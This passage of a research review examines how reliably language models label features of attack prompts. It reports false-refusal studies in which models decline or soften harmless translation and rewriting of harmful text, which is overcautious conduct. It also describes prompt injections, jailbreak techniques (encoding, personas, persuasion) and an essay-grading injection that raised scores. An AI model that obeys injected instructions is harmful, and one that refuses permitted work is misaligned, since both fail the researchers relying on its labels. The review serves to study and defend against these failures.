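Haman (2026) reports much higher agreement in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, which introduces ContentBench, a benchmark for tracking how well inexpensive models code texts. Its first part has 1,000 short posts about academic research, each labeled as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a statement of procedure. The best inexpensive models matched the reference labels on 97% to 99% of posts.

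Two models wrote the posts, and a jury of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) set the labels. Haman kept only posts on which the jury was unanimous, then read each post alongside its label to catch obvious mistakes. The 97% to 99% is therefore how often cheap models agree with expensive ones when the expensive ones are unanimous. Haman says this is not definitive evidence that the models match trained human coders.

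The errors are more informative. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of each label, the 59 models correctly identified an average of 52% of sarcastic posts, compared with 93% to 96% of posts with the other labels. Haman prints two sarcastic posts that lavishly praise tiny or fragile research findings. Only 11 models recognised the sarcasm in one and 12 in the other, and the rest labelled the posts as sincere praise. A majority vote among the models would have chosen the wrong label for both posts, with about 80% agreement.

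### Should human labels be the standard?

Most evaluations count any disagreement with a human label as the model's error. This makes sense when the construct is defined by human reactions. If a study defines a manipulative tone as one that ordinary readers find manipulative, then the judgements of enough ordinary readers determine the correct label, and a model can only predict those judgements. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that on contested subjects such as hate speech, disagreement among people is itself informative, and labels from models that mostly agree with each other could hide it.

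The argument is weaker for features with a technical definition. If a long prompt ends with an instruction to play a character, a model that finds it is right even if the human coder missed it. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, points out that human coders also get tired, lose attention and change how they apply a rule as they learn. Nakamura and colleagues argue that when a model and a careful person disagree, the text or the rule often allows both readings, so researchers should not automatically treat the human label as correct.

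Their results support this view, but a text can be difficult without being ambiguous. Haman's sarcastic posts have one sensible reading, and most models missed it. A rule can also become easier to apply without matching the concept any better, so the gain from a clearer codebook doesn't prove that the new labels are more valid.

Models have also done badly where people agreed. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) had seven models look for 121 features of rituals in 567 passages by anthropologists. On the 115 features in the larger of their two datasets, the best model averaged an F1 score of 0.41. For synchronised singing, two people reached a kappa of 0.92, while the best model's F1 score was 0.75. Kappa and F1 measure different things, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The models agreed with each other less than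 the people did, with an average kappa of 0.23 against 0.57.

This is real counter-evidence, but it isn't decisive. Some of the seven models were very small, and a single expert coded nearly all of the 115 features, so any mistakes by that expert count against the models. Goodall and colleagues also found that models did better on features where people agreed more, as we would expect if the ambiguity argument is right.

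When all five models in a study by Liu and colleagues assigned a code to a message, the human coder had assigned it only 63% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement among models to find the texts that people should review, but this would miss most of the messages where all five models assigned a code that the human coder had not.

Equal agreement rates can also hide a bias. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts are unusually polite, and that each human coder mislabels a random 10% of all prompts. A model mislabels all the polite prompts and no others. Two people will agree on about 82% of prompts (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%), and the model will agree with each person at about the same rate. Agreement alone would not distinguish the model from another human coder, but its errors all fall on polite prompts, so a study of politeness and attack success could get a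 badly wrong answer. The test with one person's label set aside would expose this extreme case, because the model would do no better on clear texts than on ambiguous ones. It could miss a milder bias mixed with real ambiguity.

A bias that people and models share is even harder to detect. Models learn from human writing and follow the same codebook as human coders, so a shared misreading is plausible. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators, and simulates this problem. When the simulated people and the model tended to make the same error, the test behaved just as it did without the shared bias. Any test that uses human labels as its reference has this limit, because a model that repeats people's mistakes agrees with them.

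Hansen proposes a way to test a model's labels without human labels. The model labels a passage and then writes new passages to fit that label, and the label passes if the new passages are similar enough to the original. In a trial on five financial and economic texts, simple sentiment labels passed for all five and clarity labels failed for three. Finer scales also caused problems. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote passages meant to be "mostly negative", it later gave them that label only 5% to 7% of the time.

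The method helps find labels that a model can't apply consistently, but a model with a consistent misconception could pass. If it mistakes flattery for manipulation, it may write flattering text when asked for manipulation and then label that text manipulative.

The evidence supports treating a human label as one good coder's reading, except where human reactions define the construct. When a person and a model disagree, researchers need to look at the text and the coding rule before deciding which label is wrong. They also need to check some texts on which people and models agree, preferably against evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading, such as a record of which features they inserted into a prompt.

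### From speeches and lesson plans to attack prompts

These arguments about what agreement can prove also apply to attack prompts, because they don't depend on the subject of the texts. But the agreement figures may not hold for them. Politicians and schoolteachers usually want readers to understand them, while someone writing an attack prompt may be trying to hide its purpose or steer any model that reads it.

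The teachers' messages are the closest match to the prompts in safety research, since both are requests to an AI system. In coding these messages, models did worst on codes that required inferring an unstated purpose. Labeling an attacker's strategy often requires the same kind of inference, and the attacker may also state a false purpose. It is reasonable to expect models to have more trouble labeling strategies than explicit instructions, but we can't tell from the teachers' messages how much more.

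ContentBench's posts resemble attacks in that Haman told the models writing them to exploit classifiers' reliance on keywords and literal meaning. The best inexpensive models still performed well, but Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an ordinary computer, matched 76% of labels on the balanced posts and only 4% on a set of particularly subtle sarcastic ones. Good results from a leading model are therefore weak evidence that labels are accurate in studies that use small open models, as Hossain and colleagues did for their vote on attack categories.

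Disagreement between coders is also a less dependable sign of ambiguity when the texts are attack prompts. Coders may differ over an encoded prompt only because some decoded it and others didn't. Researchers would have to separate these cases before using the statistical bounds that Nakamura and colleagues suggest for ambiguous texts.

Sample sizes can also mislead. If 100 attack prompts are variants of a handful of templates, a high agreement rate might reflect only a few distinct decisions.

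## Which features of attack prompts can models label reliably?

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' labels of indirect prompt injections with human labels on 1,049 cases. It describes each injection along nine dimensions, with two categories per dimension.

These labels depend on context as well as the attacker's text. For example, the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below" in a document is ordinary content if the user asked an agent to summarise the document, but a legitimate command if the user asked it to follow the document's instructions. The coder therefore reads the injected text together with the user's task and facts about the system, such as which tools the agent can use.

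### Two dimensions by rule, six by model

| Dimension | Question | How the pipeline assigns the label |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Does the system trust the source of the text? | Left out of the test |
| Fragmentation | Does the attack come in one piece or several? | Rule: one string or a list in the data file |
| Presentation visibility | Can the user see the text? | Model, if the carrier can hide text |
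| Instruction interpretability | Can a reviewer understand it without decoding or translation? | Rule: encoding record or trial decoding |
| Conditionality | Does the attack depend on a stated condition? | Model |
| Agent state modification | Does it try to change what the agent remembers? | Model, if the system has memory |
| Topic relation | Does it concern the same subject as the user's task? | Model |
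| Intended effect | Does it change the agent's actions, or only their content? | Model |
| Original-task completion | Does it leave the user's task intact? | Model |

The four labelling models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, and two versions of GPT-5.6 named Luna and Terra. Each received the definitions, examples and decision rules for the dimensions it was labelling, and returned a label with a one-sentence reason.

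All four versions of the pipeline matched the human labels perfectly on fragmentation and interpretability. This was guaranteed because the same fixed rules assign those labels whichever model is running, and Chang and colleagues don't count it as evidence of the models' ability. An average of accuracy across the dimensions should exclude these two.

The perfect scores are also weak evidence about the rules. The fragmentation rule checks how the data file stores the attack, so whoever prepared the file had already decided whether the attack was fragmented. The interpretability rule is narrower than its definition, which includes text that a reviewer would need to translate. The program tries to decode only Base64 and hexadecimal (another way of writing data as letters and digits), and otherwise relies on a record of the encoding. It would miss an instruction in a language the reviewer can't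 read unless that record included it.

The models' labelling errors were concentrated in topic relation, intended effect and task completion, which all require the coder to compare the attack with what the user wanted. The three newer models generally beat GPT-5.4-mini on topic relation and task completion, most clearly in the banking cases. Price mattered less, since Luna labelled the whole set for about $0.91 and was roughly as accurate as Terra, which cost eight times as much.

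### How much evidence 1,049 cases provide

Chang and colleagues made the reference labels themselves and do not report how often human annotators agreed. The accuracy scores therefore measure how well the models reproduced one team's reading of its own rules. Without a measure of human agreement, we can't tell whether a model that falls short on topic relation is weak or whether people would disagree about the same cases.

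There is also less evidence than the number of cases suggests. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, supplies 949 of them by pairing user tasks with attack goals. Its largest part, set in an office workspace, has 560 cases built from 40 user tasks, which implies 14 attack goals. The model must judge conditionality from the attack text alone, so the 560 labels reflect about 14 distinct decisions. If the model misread one goal every time, 40 labels would be wrong and accuracy on this part would fall by about seven percentage points.

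Topic relation must be judged separately for each pairing of an attack with a task, but the model's answers are still correlated. A model that treats all payments as one topic will make the same mistake whenever a payment attack is paired with a payment task. An ordinary confidence interval, which assumes the 560 cases are independent, would therefore be far too narrow.

The remaining 100 cases are more varied. People wrote 95 of the attacks for the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, and the other five come from Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks on an agent's memory. All four models labelled agent state modification correctly on those five, but a model that gets five out of five right could still have a true accuracy as low as about 48%.

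### Two disagreements about what the rules mean

Chang and colleagues present four cases in which a model's label differs from the reference label. They chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of error is. Two of them show how much a label can depend on a convention in the codebook.

In the first case, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill. The injected instruction is to send a transaction to another account and include the name of the user's music streaming service, which would leak private information. The reference label is "off-topic". Luna labeled the attack "on-topic" on the grounds that it changes the transaction within the user's bill-payment workflow.

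Under the written rule, an attack is on-topic if it manipulates or replaces the outcome the user wanted. Sharing a tool or mechanism is not enough. The user wanted a particular bill paid, and the extra transfer doesn't alter that bill, so the reference label of off-topic follows the rule. But "topic" could also reasonably mean the kind of activity, in which case both requests are about making payments. Chang and colleagues apply their narrow reading consistently, treating a hotel booking and a flight booking as different topics, and they accept that an operator might define topics differently. A researcher who wants to know whether attacks work better when they resemble the user's request might well prefer the broader reading, which would make Luna's answer correct.

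In the second case, the attack targets an agent that manages medical appointments. The injected text contains an instruction to cancel an appointment whenever the answer to a question is −1, followed by a request to calculate 0 − 1. Luna labelled the attack "conditional", but the reference label is "unconditional" because the condition is always true.

The codebook supports both answers. In the taxonomy, a conditional attack requests an action only if a stated condition is met, and the arithmetic fits this description because the condition may be met immediately. The decision rules given to the model are stricter and require an *unresolved* condition, one that the attack text hasn't already settled. But the same rules also treat an explicit "if" or "when" as sufficient.

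The purpose of the label can settle whether an attack whose condition is always true counts as conditional. Chang and colleagues record conditionality because some defences test an agent's behavior with a substitute task, and a conditional attack may stay inactive during that test. If the condition is always true, the attack would still activate, so it belongs with the unconditional ones. A study of how the words "whenever" and "if" affect a target model would need to label the same attack conditional.

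In one of the other two disagreements, GPT-5.4-mini labeled a request to forward an email as disrupting the user's task, although the attack included no instruction to abandon that task. This is a clear error under the written rule. In the other, the attack was an order to transfer as much money as possible. Luna labeled it as changing only the details of a payment, but the reference label is a change to the agent's actions, perhaps because the agent would first have to look up the balance. Chang and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because the reference labels came without recorded reasons. The models had to give a reason for every label, and it would help if human coders did the same for borderline cases.

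The team also used this pipeline to check new model-generated attacks, so any convention the pipeline misapplies could affect those cases too.

### Learning to predict human ratings

A model can also learn a feature from examples instead of following written rules. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, did this with messages from medical students to simulated patients. Six people rated each of 2,302 messages on four features. The researchers trained seven BERT-type models (small language models suited to scoring text) to predict the average ratings and kept the best model for each feature.

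| Feature | Rating scale | R² | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 1 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Medical relevance | 1 to 3 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Ethical behaviour | 1 to 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Contextual distraction | 1 to 4 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the model predicts. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every message the average rating. Ethical behaviour has the lowest R², but its typical error is the smallest relative to the length of the scale. Its ratings must therefore have varied less relative to the scale, which left less variation for a model to predict.

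The models therefore failed to predict 40% to 50% of the variation. Some of that is probably noise in the ratings, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report how well the six raters agreed, so we can't tell how much. They also chose the best of seven models using the same error figures they report, which makes the results slightly optimistic.

The researchers then used the predicted ratings to detect jailbreaks. For the final test, they set aside 281 messages from 11 of the 158 conversations. The published scores imply that 61 of these messages were jailbreaks. The most accurate detector using predicted ratings found 50 of them and raised 17 false alarms. The same type of detector found 55, with 14 false alarms, when it used the human ratings. Replacing people with models seems to have made detection somewhat less accurate, but a difference of five messages could come from one or two conversations.

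The study also counts a message as a jailbreak partly because it is unprofessional, irrelevant or unethical, so the definition itself creates some link between the features and the outcome.

The jailbreak labels also had problems. Human annotators marked "You seem a little disoriented. Does this happen often?" as a jailbreak, although a doctor might well ask it, and marked "YEH LET'S GET BUSY SON" as harmless. Nguyen and colleagues attribute several of the detector's apparent mistakes to such inconsistent human judgements. A more capable labelling model couldn't fix those mistakes, because it would still have to match inconsistent labels.

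### Obfuscation

Encoded text is the easiest common feature to label. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, creates most of its obfuscated prompts with short programs. These programs convert a request into Base64, ROT13 (which shifts each letter by 13 places), leetspeak (which replaces letters with similar-looking digits) or pictures made of characters. The researchers chose the conversion, so they know the correct label, and the prompts can be used to measure a labelling model's sensitivity without anyone reading them.

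Researchers should run prompts of unknown origin through a decoder first. A labelling model is more useful for text the decoder can't explain, such as an improvised code or a mixture of languages.

Other kinds of obfuscation are much harder to label. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sorted attack techniques into seven families and labelled 1,364 dialogues by hand. The dialogues came from a challenge in which 48 students tried to make a model misbehave, mostly in Italian. The obfuscation family includes requests reworded with synonyms or paraphrases. A labeller who sees only the final prompt often can't know whether it was reworded, because there is no original to compare it with. A better model or a more careful person wouldn't solve this. Researchers need the original request, or they should define the feature as unusual wording, which a labeller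 can at least judge from the prompt.

Chang and colleagues distinguish visibility from interpretability. An instruction in a web page's hidden code is hidden but readable, while a Base64 string on the page is visible but needs decoding. A single "obfuscation" label would merge these cases, even though showing reviewers the full page source would expose the hidden instruction and leave the Base64 string unreadable.

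### Persona

A persona instruction is usually explicit, so a labelling model can cite the words that give it. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, had a model label thousands of prompt injections by construction technique and cite the words supporting each label. This makes false positives quick to find, because a person only has to check whether the cited words assign the target model a role. The citations don't help find personas the model missed.

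The hard part is deciding whose role a prompt describes. One prompt in *BELLS-O*, categorized under authority and obedience, begins "Role: Raj, Lead System Engineer of the City Power Grid". Those words alone don't show whether the model should play Raj or Raj is giving it orders. A keyword search is therefore useful only as a first filter.

Researchers who take persona labels from an existing taxonomy should check what else the category contains. In the student challenge, the family called "Impersonation Attacks & Fictional Scenarios" covers 696 dialogues, 15.1% of which succeeded. This is not the success rate of personas alone, because the family includes both role play and requests presented as academic research or as part of a story, with no character for the model to play. Even the narrower role-play label is mixed. In 240 of its 331 appearances in combined attacks, the model had to act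 as another AI, often one without restrictions.

Giarrusso and colleagues do not report a measure of agreement between coders for role play or any other technique. Good agreement seems likely for direct instructions to play a character, but researchers would have to measure it under their own definition.

### Tone

Some parts of tone are easy to count. Giarrusso and colleagues treat writing a request in capitals as a technique for simulating authority, and a program can calculate the exact share of capital letters. If "command tone" means imperative grammar, as Pan and colleagues define it, grammar software is a natural way to detect it and would be easier to audit than a model's label.

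Whether a message is rude, threatening or manipulative depends on the reader. The closest measurement of this is the professionalism ratings in the clinical study. Even models trained on thousands of ratings predicted only 59% of the variation in those ratings.

The labelling instructions can also change a model's labels. Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024), in *Personas with Attitudes*, asked two small open models to mark 571 social media posts as toxic or not. They ran each model 1,000 times with a different persona description in the instructions each time, and 1,000 times with none. Agreement with the human majority labels varied much more across the runs with personas. When the researchers ran 30 selected personas another 30 times each, the personas' ranking by agreement with the human labels stayed almost the same.

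Many labelling prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as security expert. These results suggest that the role can shift tone labels in a consistent direction, which rerunning the same prompt would not reveal. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect may be smaller or larger in current ones. Researchers can easily test for it by changing the role and comparing the labels.

If a label is meant to capture how ordinary readers react, several readers should rate a sample of the prompts. Their average rating is a better standard for the model's labels than one person's yes or no, because it separates a prompt that half the raters find threatening from one that all of them do.

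### Persuasion strategy

One sentence can persuade in several ways at once. For example, "Doctors agree that every hour of delay costs lives" appeals to authority, urgency and emotion. The same appeal can be worded in almost any way, so keyword rules help little. Repetition, which Giarrusso and colleagues count as a form of persuasion, is an exception because a program can detect it.

Four studies from 2026 measured agreement on labels of this kind:

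- *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) compares three models that labelled 10,600 messages from dialogues about donating to charity, using 41 strategies.
- *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares GPT-5.1 with two members of the research team on 100 items.
- *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) covers comments that AI agents posted covertly in a field experiment. Its most closely checked labels concern cognitive biases.
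- *PsychJail* (2026) covers jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Three people checked whether 300 messages really used the tactic assigned to them.

| Study | Between people | Between model and people | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* | Not measured | Expert confirmed 84 of 100 labels | 0.38 to 0.54 |
| *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* | 0.66 | 0.57 and 0.74 | 0.82 |
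| *How Far Did They Go?* | 0.84 | 0.90 and 0.92 | – |
| *PsychJail* | 0.74 | Precision 0.93, sensitivity 0.89 | – |

The agreement figures are kappas, except for the 0.74 between people in *PsychJail*, which is an alpha.

*How Far Did They Go?* reports the highest scores, but they are the least informative because the researchers revised their label definitions using the same comments on which they then measured accuracy. They describe the result as an upper bound. The charity study's count of 84 confirmed labels probably also overstates the model's accuracy, because the expert checked the model's labels instead of coding the messages independently.

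In the charity study, all three models chose the same strategy for only 34% of messages, which shows how much the choice of model can matter. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, by contrast, GPT-5.1 and another model, GLM-5.2, agreed with each other (0.82) more than the two people did. That figure alone would have given too favourable an impression, but GPT-5.1 also agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, so it looks like a usable coder for that task.

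The prompts in *PsychJail* are the closest to those that concern safety researchers, and its figures are encouraging. The human labelers didn't know the judging models' labels, and the sample deliberately included extra messages on which those models disagreed. But the task was to decide whether a message used one named tactic, which is easier than choosing from a long list.

It also showed that labels taken from an attack generator's instructions can be wrong. Some opening messages were labeled with a specific tactic, such as storytelling, but contained only small talk. Unlike a program that converts text to Base64, a model may not follow its instructions every time, so researchers still have to check the text.

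A stricter voting rule, which keeps a label only when every model assigns it, can remove some doubtful labels, but it also discards true cases that any one model misses. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) applied this rule to three models' labels of persuasion in product descriptions. The models generally agreed less than people did, particularly on subjective categories, and none of them found any examples of one category, fabricated negative claims.

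### When categories overlap

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 prompts both assign a persona and encode the request, and the other 600 do only one of these. Two coders recognise every persona and every encoding, but the codebook allows only one label per prompt. If each coder picks the main technique at random in the mixed prompts, they will disagree on about 200, and their agreement will be about 80%. With a separate yes-or-no label for each feature, the same coders would agree on every prompt.

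Maple and colleagues assign each prompt a single category and leave out prompts with no clearly dominant mechanism, which avoids some of these disagreements. Applied to the student challenge, this rule could exclude a large share of the data. The tables of Giarrusso and colleagues contain about 2,300 family labels for some 1,250 dialogues that used a technique, or nearly two per dialogue. Allowing several labels per prompt suits such data better. The three-way strategy field in LLMail-Inject has the same weakness, because it also allows only one choice.

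Another option is a priority rule. Chang and colleagues label any attack that changes both an agent's actions and their content as a change to actions. Coders can follow this rule easily, but it leaves many attacks that change content out of the "content-only" group.

Separate labels don't help when the definitions overlap. Maple and colleagues, for example, class leetspeak as a perturbation, a small change to the surface of the text, and keep encoding as a separate family, whereas *BELLS-O* lists leetspeak as an encoding. Coders trained on these two schemes would disagree about whether a leetspeak prompt is encoded, even if both had read it correctly.

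Giarrusso and colleagues also tested how well GPT-5 could name the techniques in 91 successful attacks, and it missed most of the labels that people had assigned. Adding their taxonomy to its instructions raised the average share of labels it found from 22% to 26% for technique families and from 14% to 20% for more specific techniques.

These results probably understate how well GPT-5 could label techniques. The human annotators had labelled every technique in a dialogue, but the researchers asked GPT-5 only for those likely to make the target model comply. If GPT-5 left out a technique because it seemed ineffective, that would count as a miss. The researchers also don't report precision, so we don't know how many of the techniques GPT-5 named were wrong.

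Models agree more when categories are merged. In the charity study, kappa between models rose from 0.38–0.54 for the 41 strategies to 0.44–0.62 for broader categories, and to 0.66–0.75 for the split between persuasion and conversation management. But researchers can't use that split to find out whether flattery works better than an appeal to authority. For that, they would do better to drop most of the 41 strategies, write detailed rules for flattery and appeals to authority, and measure agreement on each.

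## What goes wrong when the text to be labelled is itself an attack?

Unlike a politician's speech, an attack prompt often contains instructions for a language model, and the language model labelling it may follow them instead of describing the prompt. The model may also refuse to answer, fail to read an encoded or foreign-language passage, or react to a harmful subject instead of looking for the feature in question.

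Some of these failures leave gaps in the data, which researchers can count. Others produce a wrong label that looks normal, and those are harder to find.

### Obeying the prompt

The clearest measurement of such an attack's effect comes from school exams. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade Estonian ninth-grade essays on nine criteria, each worth up to 3 points. They then took 100 randomly chosen essays, added a sentence telling the grader to award the maximum score, and had the model grade them again. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

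The added sentence raised scores, but not to full marks for every essay. Without it, the model's average for all the ninth-grade essays was about 17.8. If the 100 essays were typical, their scores could have risen by about 9 points, so the sentence produced roughly 70% of the possible increase. A partial effect like this is hard to notice, because an essay whose score rises from 14 to 20 just looks like a better essay.

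Karjus and colleagues describe this as a small investigation of one model. Their grading prompt had no protection against inserted instructions. They suggest telling the model to ignore commands inside the essay, but they didn't test whether that works.

The added sentence was also aimed at the grader. Most attack prompts are aimed at a target model, and the people who write them don't know what a labelling model will later be asked, so deliberate tampering with a feature label should be rare. It seems more likely that the labelling model will mistakenly follow instructions meant for the target model. If it writes a poem as instructed, the researchers would notice because a poem isn't a valid label. But if the instruction is to confirm with one word, the model might answer "yes", which looks like any other label.

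The labelling instructions for LLMail-Inject partly solve this problem by counting an email that openly addresses the AI assistant as an attack, so the order itself is evidence for the label. However, an email that manipulated the model into giving the wrong label would probably be labelled "not an attack", and the researchers' review of 200 labels may have included few from that group.

Newer models resist inserted instructions better, but not completely. Chang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, one of their labelling models, work as an office agent on 40 AgentDojo cases that contained attacks. None of the attacks succeeded. They then had another model rewrite the attacks so that, among other changes, each one stayed on the user's topic and altered only the content of the agent's work. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about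 7% and 33%.

The figure comes from Luna carrying out tasks, so it doesn't estimate how often Luna would obey a prompt it was labelling. It is still a reason not to assume that recent models are immune. An instruction that changed a label would also stay on topic and alter only the content of the answer.

A labelling model can also be misled by a prompt that it believes but doesn't obey. Suppose a user asks an agent to run a security check, and the attack text falsely claims that the check has passed. If the labelling model believes this, it might conclude that the attack leaves the user's task intact, even though the attack replaces the result the user wanted. Chang and colleagues instruct their labelling models to treat the attack text as evidence of what the attacker wants, not as evidence that any event, check or result it mentions is real.

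### Refusing to label

Attack prompts are full of harmful requests. Labelling such a request is harmless, but the text might still trigger a refusal.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested how nine models handle harmful text in ordinary work. They combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine harmless tasks, including translation, summarising and explanation. An automated filter then checked whether each response contained harmful content. The average rate ranged from 4% for Llama 3 to 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it varied widely by subject:

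| Model | All content | Graphic violence | Sexual content | Self-harm instructions | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4% | 17% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22% | 40% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 71% | 32% | 33% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 80% | 57% | 7% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 44% | 66% | 54% | 37% | 19% |

Chu and colleagues treat a harmful response as a safety failure, whereas researchers who need labels are concerned that the model will not finish the task.

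The remaining responses were not all refusals, because a model could also tone the text down or write something harmless about it. The filter also agreed with human annotators only about 81% of the time. Translation is the best indicator of refusals, since a faithful translation of a harmful text is itself harmful. Qwen3 produced harmful translations of 96% of the texts and Gemini 3 Pro of 61%, so Gemini seems to have refused to translate or softened many of them.

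None of the nine tasks was labelling, and a "yes" or "no" contains nothing harmful, so labelling may cause fewer refusals. The results still suggest refusals will vary by subject. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate was 80% for graphic violence and 7% for self-harm instructions, so a dataset with both subjects could end up with far fewer labels for graphic violence.

Counts from an actual labelling task are more reassuring. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model was asked to label 7,838 texts as hateful or not, and it gave neither label for 48 of them (0.6%). The researchers counted 29 outputs that didn't exactly match an allowed label, which may include formatting slips as well as refusals. In the same run, 1,018 valid labels disagreed with the human ones, about 21 times the number of missing labels.

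But a low refusal rate on one dataset doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language. Their refusal rates on three English datasets ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%. Mixtral had the lowest rate of any model on one dataset (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%). The latter dataset contains many more names of social groups, which the researchers think leads models to overestimate how harmful a post is.

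The wording of the labelling prompt could also affect whether a model refuses. Chu and colleagues asked six models to translate 94 hateful texts, and in one version told them to check the text for safety first. With the check, the rate of harmful translations fell below 5% for five of the models and from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Whether a model translated a text nearly always matched its own safety judgement. If labelling works the same way, a prompt that asks whether a text is harmful and then asks about its tone could cause refusals that the tone question alone would not. Researchers who need both labels can avoid this risk by asking for them in separate prompts.

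### Text the labelling model can't read

A labelling model that can't read a prompt may answer "no" because it found no sign of the feature, without reporting that it couldn't read the prompt.

*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Bengali social media posts. On average, the models missed about 37 of the 46 posts that people had labelled hateful and 26 of the 35 labelled sarcastic, giving default answers such as "No", "Neutral" or "Other" instead. The language is probably only part of the explanation, because the models in Haman's benchmark missed about half of sarcastic posts in English, and *MultiSoc-4D* was designed to study how labelling instructions push models towards default answers.

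Labels of attack prompts can also be wrong when the labelling model is weaker than the target model. Chang and colleagues point out that an agent may understand languages or encodings that a small detection model doesn't. If a prompt contains an encoded persona instruction, a weak labelling model would then record no persona, even though the target model had decoded and followed the instruction. These errors would tend to affect successful attacks, because an encoded request usually works only if the target model can decode it.

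A labelling model might also decode text that the target model couldn't, and correctly record a persona in it. The label would describe the prompt accurately, but the persona couldn't explain the target's response. For encoded prompts, researchers therefore need to know both what the text contained and whether the target model could decode it.

### When the subject distracts from the feature

Suppose two prompts have identical wording except that one asks for a cake recipe and the other for a weapon. If the codebook defines tone by how a request is phrased, both should get the same tone label. A labelling model might still label the second as more manipulative because its subject is alarming.

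Direct evidence on this is scarce. In the Hatebench study, the model labelled 748 texts hateful that people had not, and did not label 270 that people had. The model may have been too quick to label texts on sensitive subjects as hateful, or it may have applied a different definition of hate.

A dataset like the one Pan and colleagues used would allow a better test, because it combines each of 100 templates with 50 different requests. If the tone label for a template's wording changes when only the request changes, the request's subject is affecting the label.

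Damianakis and Psounis avoided much of the problem by replacing the attacker's request with a placeholder, so the labelling model saw how a prompt was built but usually not what the attacker wanted. This probably prevents some refusals too. The method only works if the request can be cut out cleanly, which isn't possible when a story spreads it over several paragraphs. It also doesn't suit features that depend on the request, such as whether the stated reason for it is plausible.

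### How missing labels bias a comparison

Labelling is likely to fail more often on attacks that succeed, because a prompt that overrides the target model's instructions may also override the labelling model's. These failures could bias a study's comparisons, whereas labels missing at random would only reduce its precision. The risk is greatest when the same model is both target and labeller, as GPT-4o was in Pan and colleagues' study.

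Refusals could also work in the opposite direction. A jailbreak succeeds by not triggering the target model's refusal, so a labelling model with similar training might mostly refuse the attacks that failed. Translation tests by Chu and colleagues give this some support. Four of the six models produced harmful translations 29 to 49 percentage points less often when the whole text was harmful than when 10% of it was. A harmful request surrounded by harmless text may therefore get past both the target model and the labelling model. Researchers have to check in their own data whether the labelling model refuses successful attacks or failed ones more often.

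In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, half assign a persona. Attacks succeed with 200 of the 500 persona prompts and 100 of the 500 others, so the true rates are 40% and 20%. The labelling model returns no label for 100 prompts, 90 of which were successful attacks. If the researchers drop those prompts, the result depends on which ones they were:

| Prompts with missing labels | Success rate with persona | Success rate without persona |
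|---|---|---|
| None | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| A mix of both groups, in proportion | 140 of 436 (32%) | 70 of 464 (15%) |
| Only persona prompts | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Only prompts without a persona | 200 of 500 (40%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) |

When the chance of a missing label depends only on whether the attack succeeded, both rates fall but personas still appear to roughly double success. The comparison becomes badly misleading when that chance also depends on the persona. This could easily happen, for example if the labelling model sometimes replies as the persona.

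Recording a missing label as "no" can be even worse. If all 100 unlabelled prompts assigned a persona, this would put them in the group without personas, which would then have 190 successes in 600 prompts, a rate of 32%. The persona group's rate would be 27.5%, so personas would seem to make attacks *less* successful. A program that treats every answer other than "yes" as "no" would make this mistake without warning.

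Researchers who record which labels are missing can estimate how uncertain their result is, because they still know which of those attacks succeeded. If only persona prompts are missing labels, they would see 110 successes among 400 persona prompts, 100 among 500 others, and 90 among 100 unlabelled ones. They can then calculate the difference in success rates under the most extreme ways of dividing the unlabelled prompts between the two groups. It ranges from 5 percentage points higher for prompts without personas to 21 points higher for persona prompts, so with 10% of labels missing, even the direction of the effect can be unknown.

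Labels that are wrong because the model obeyed the text or could not read it can create the same kind of bias, but they leave no missing labels to count. When the error rate depends on the outcome, this is called differential error.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

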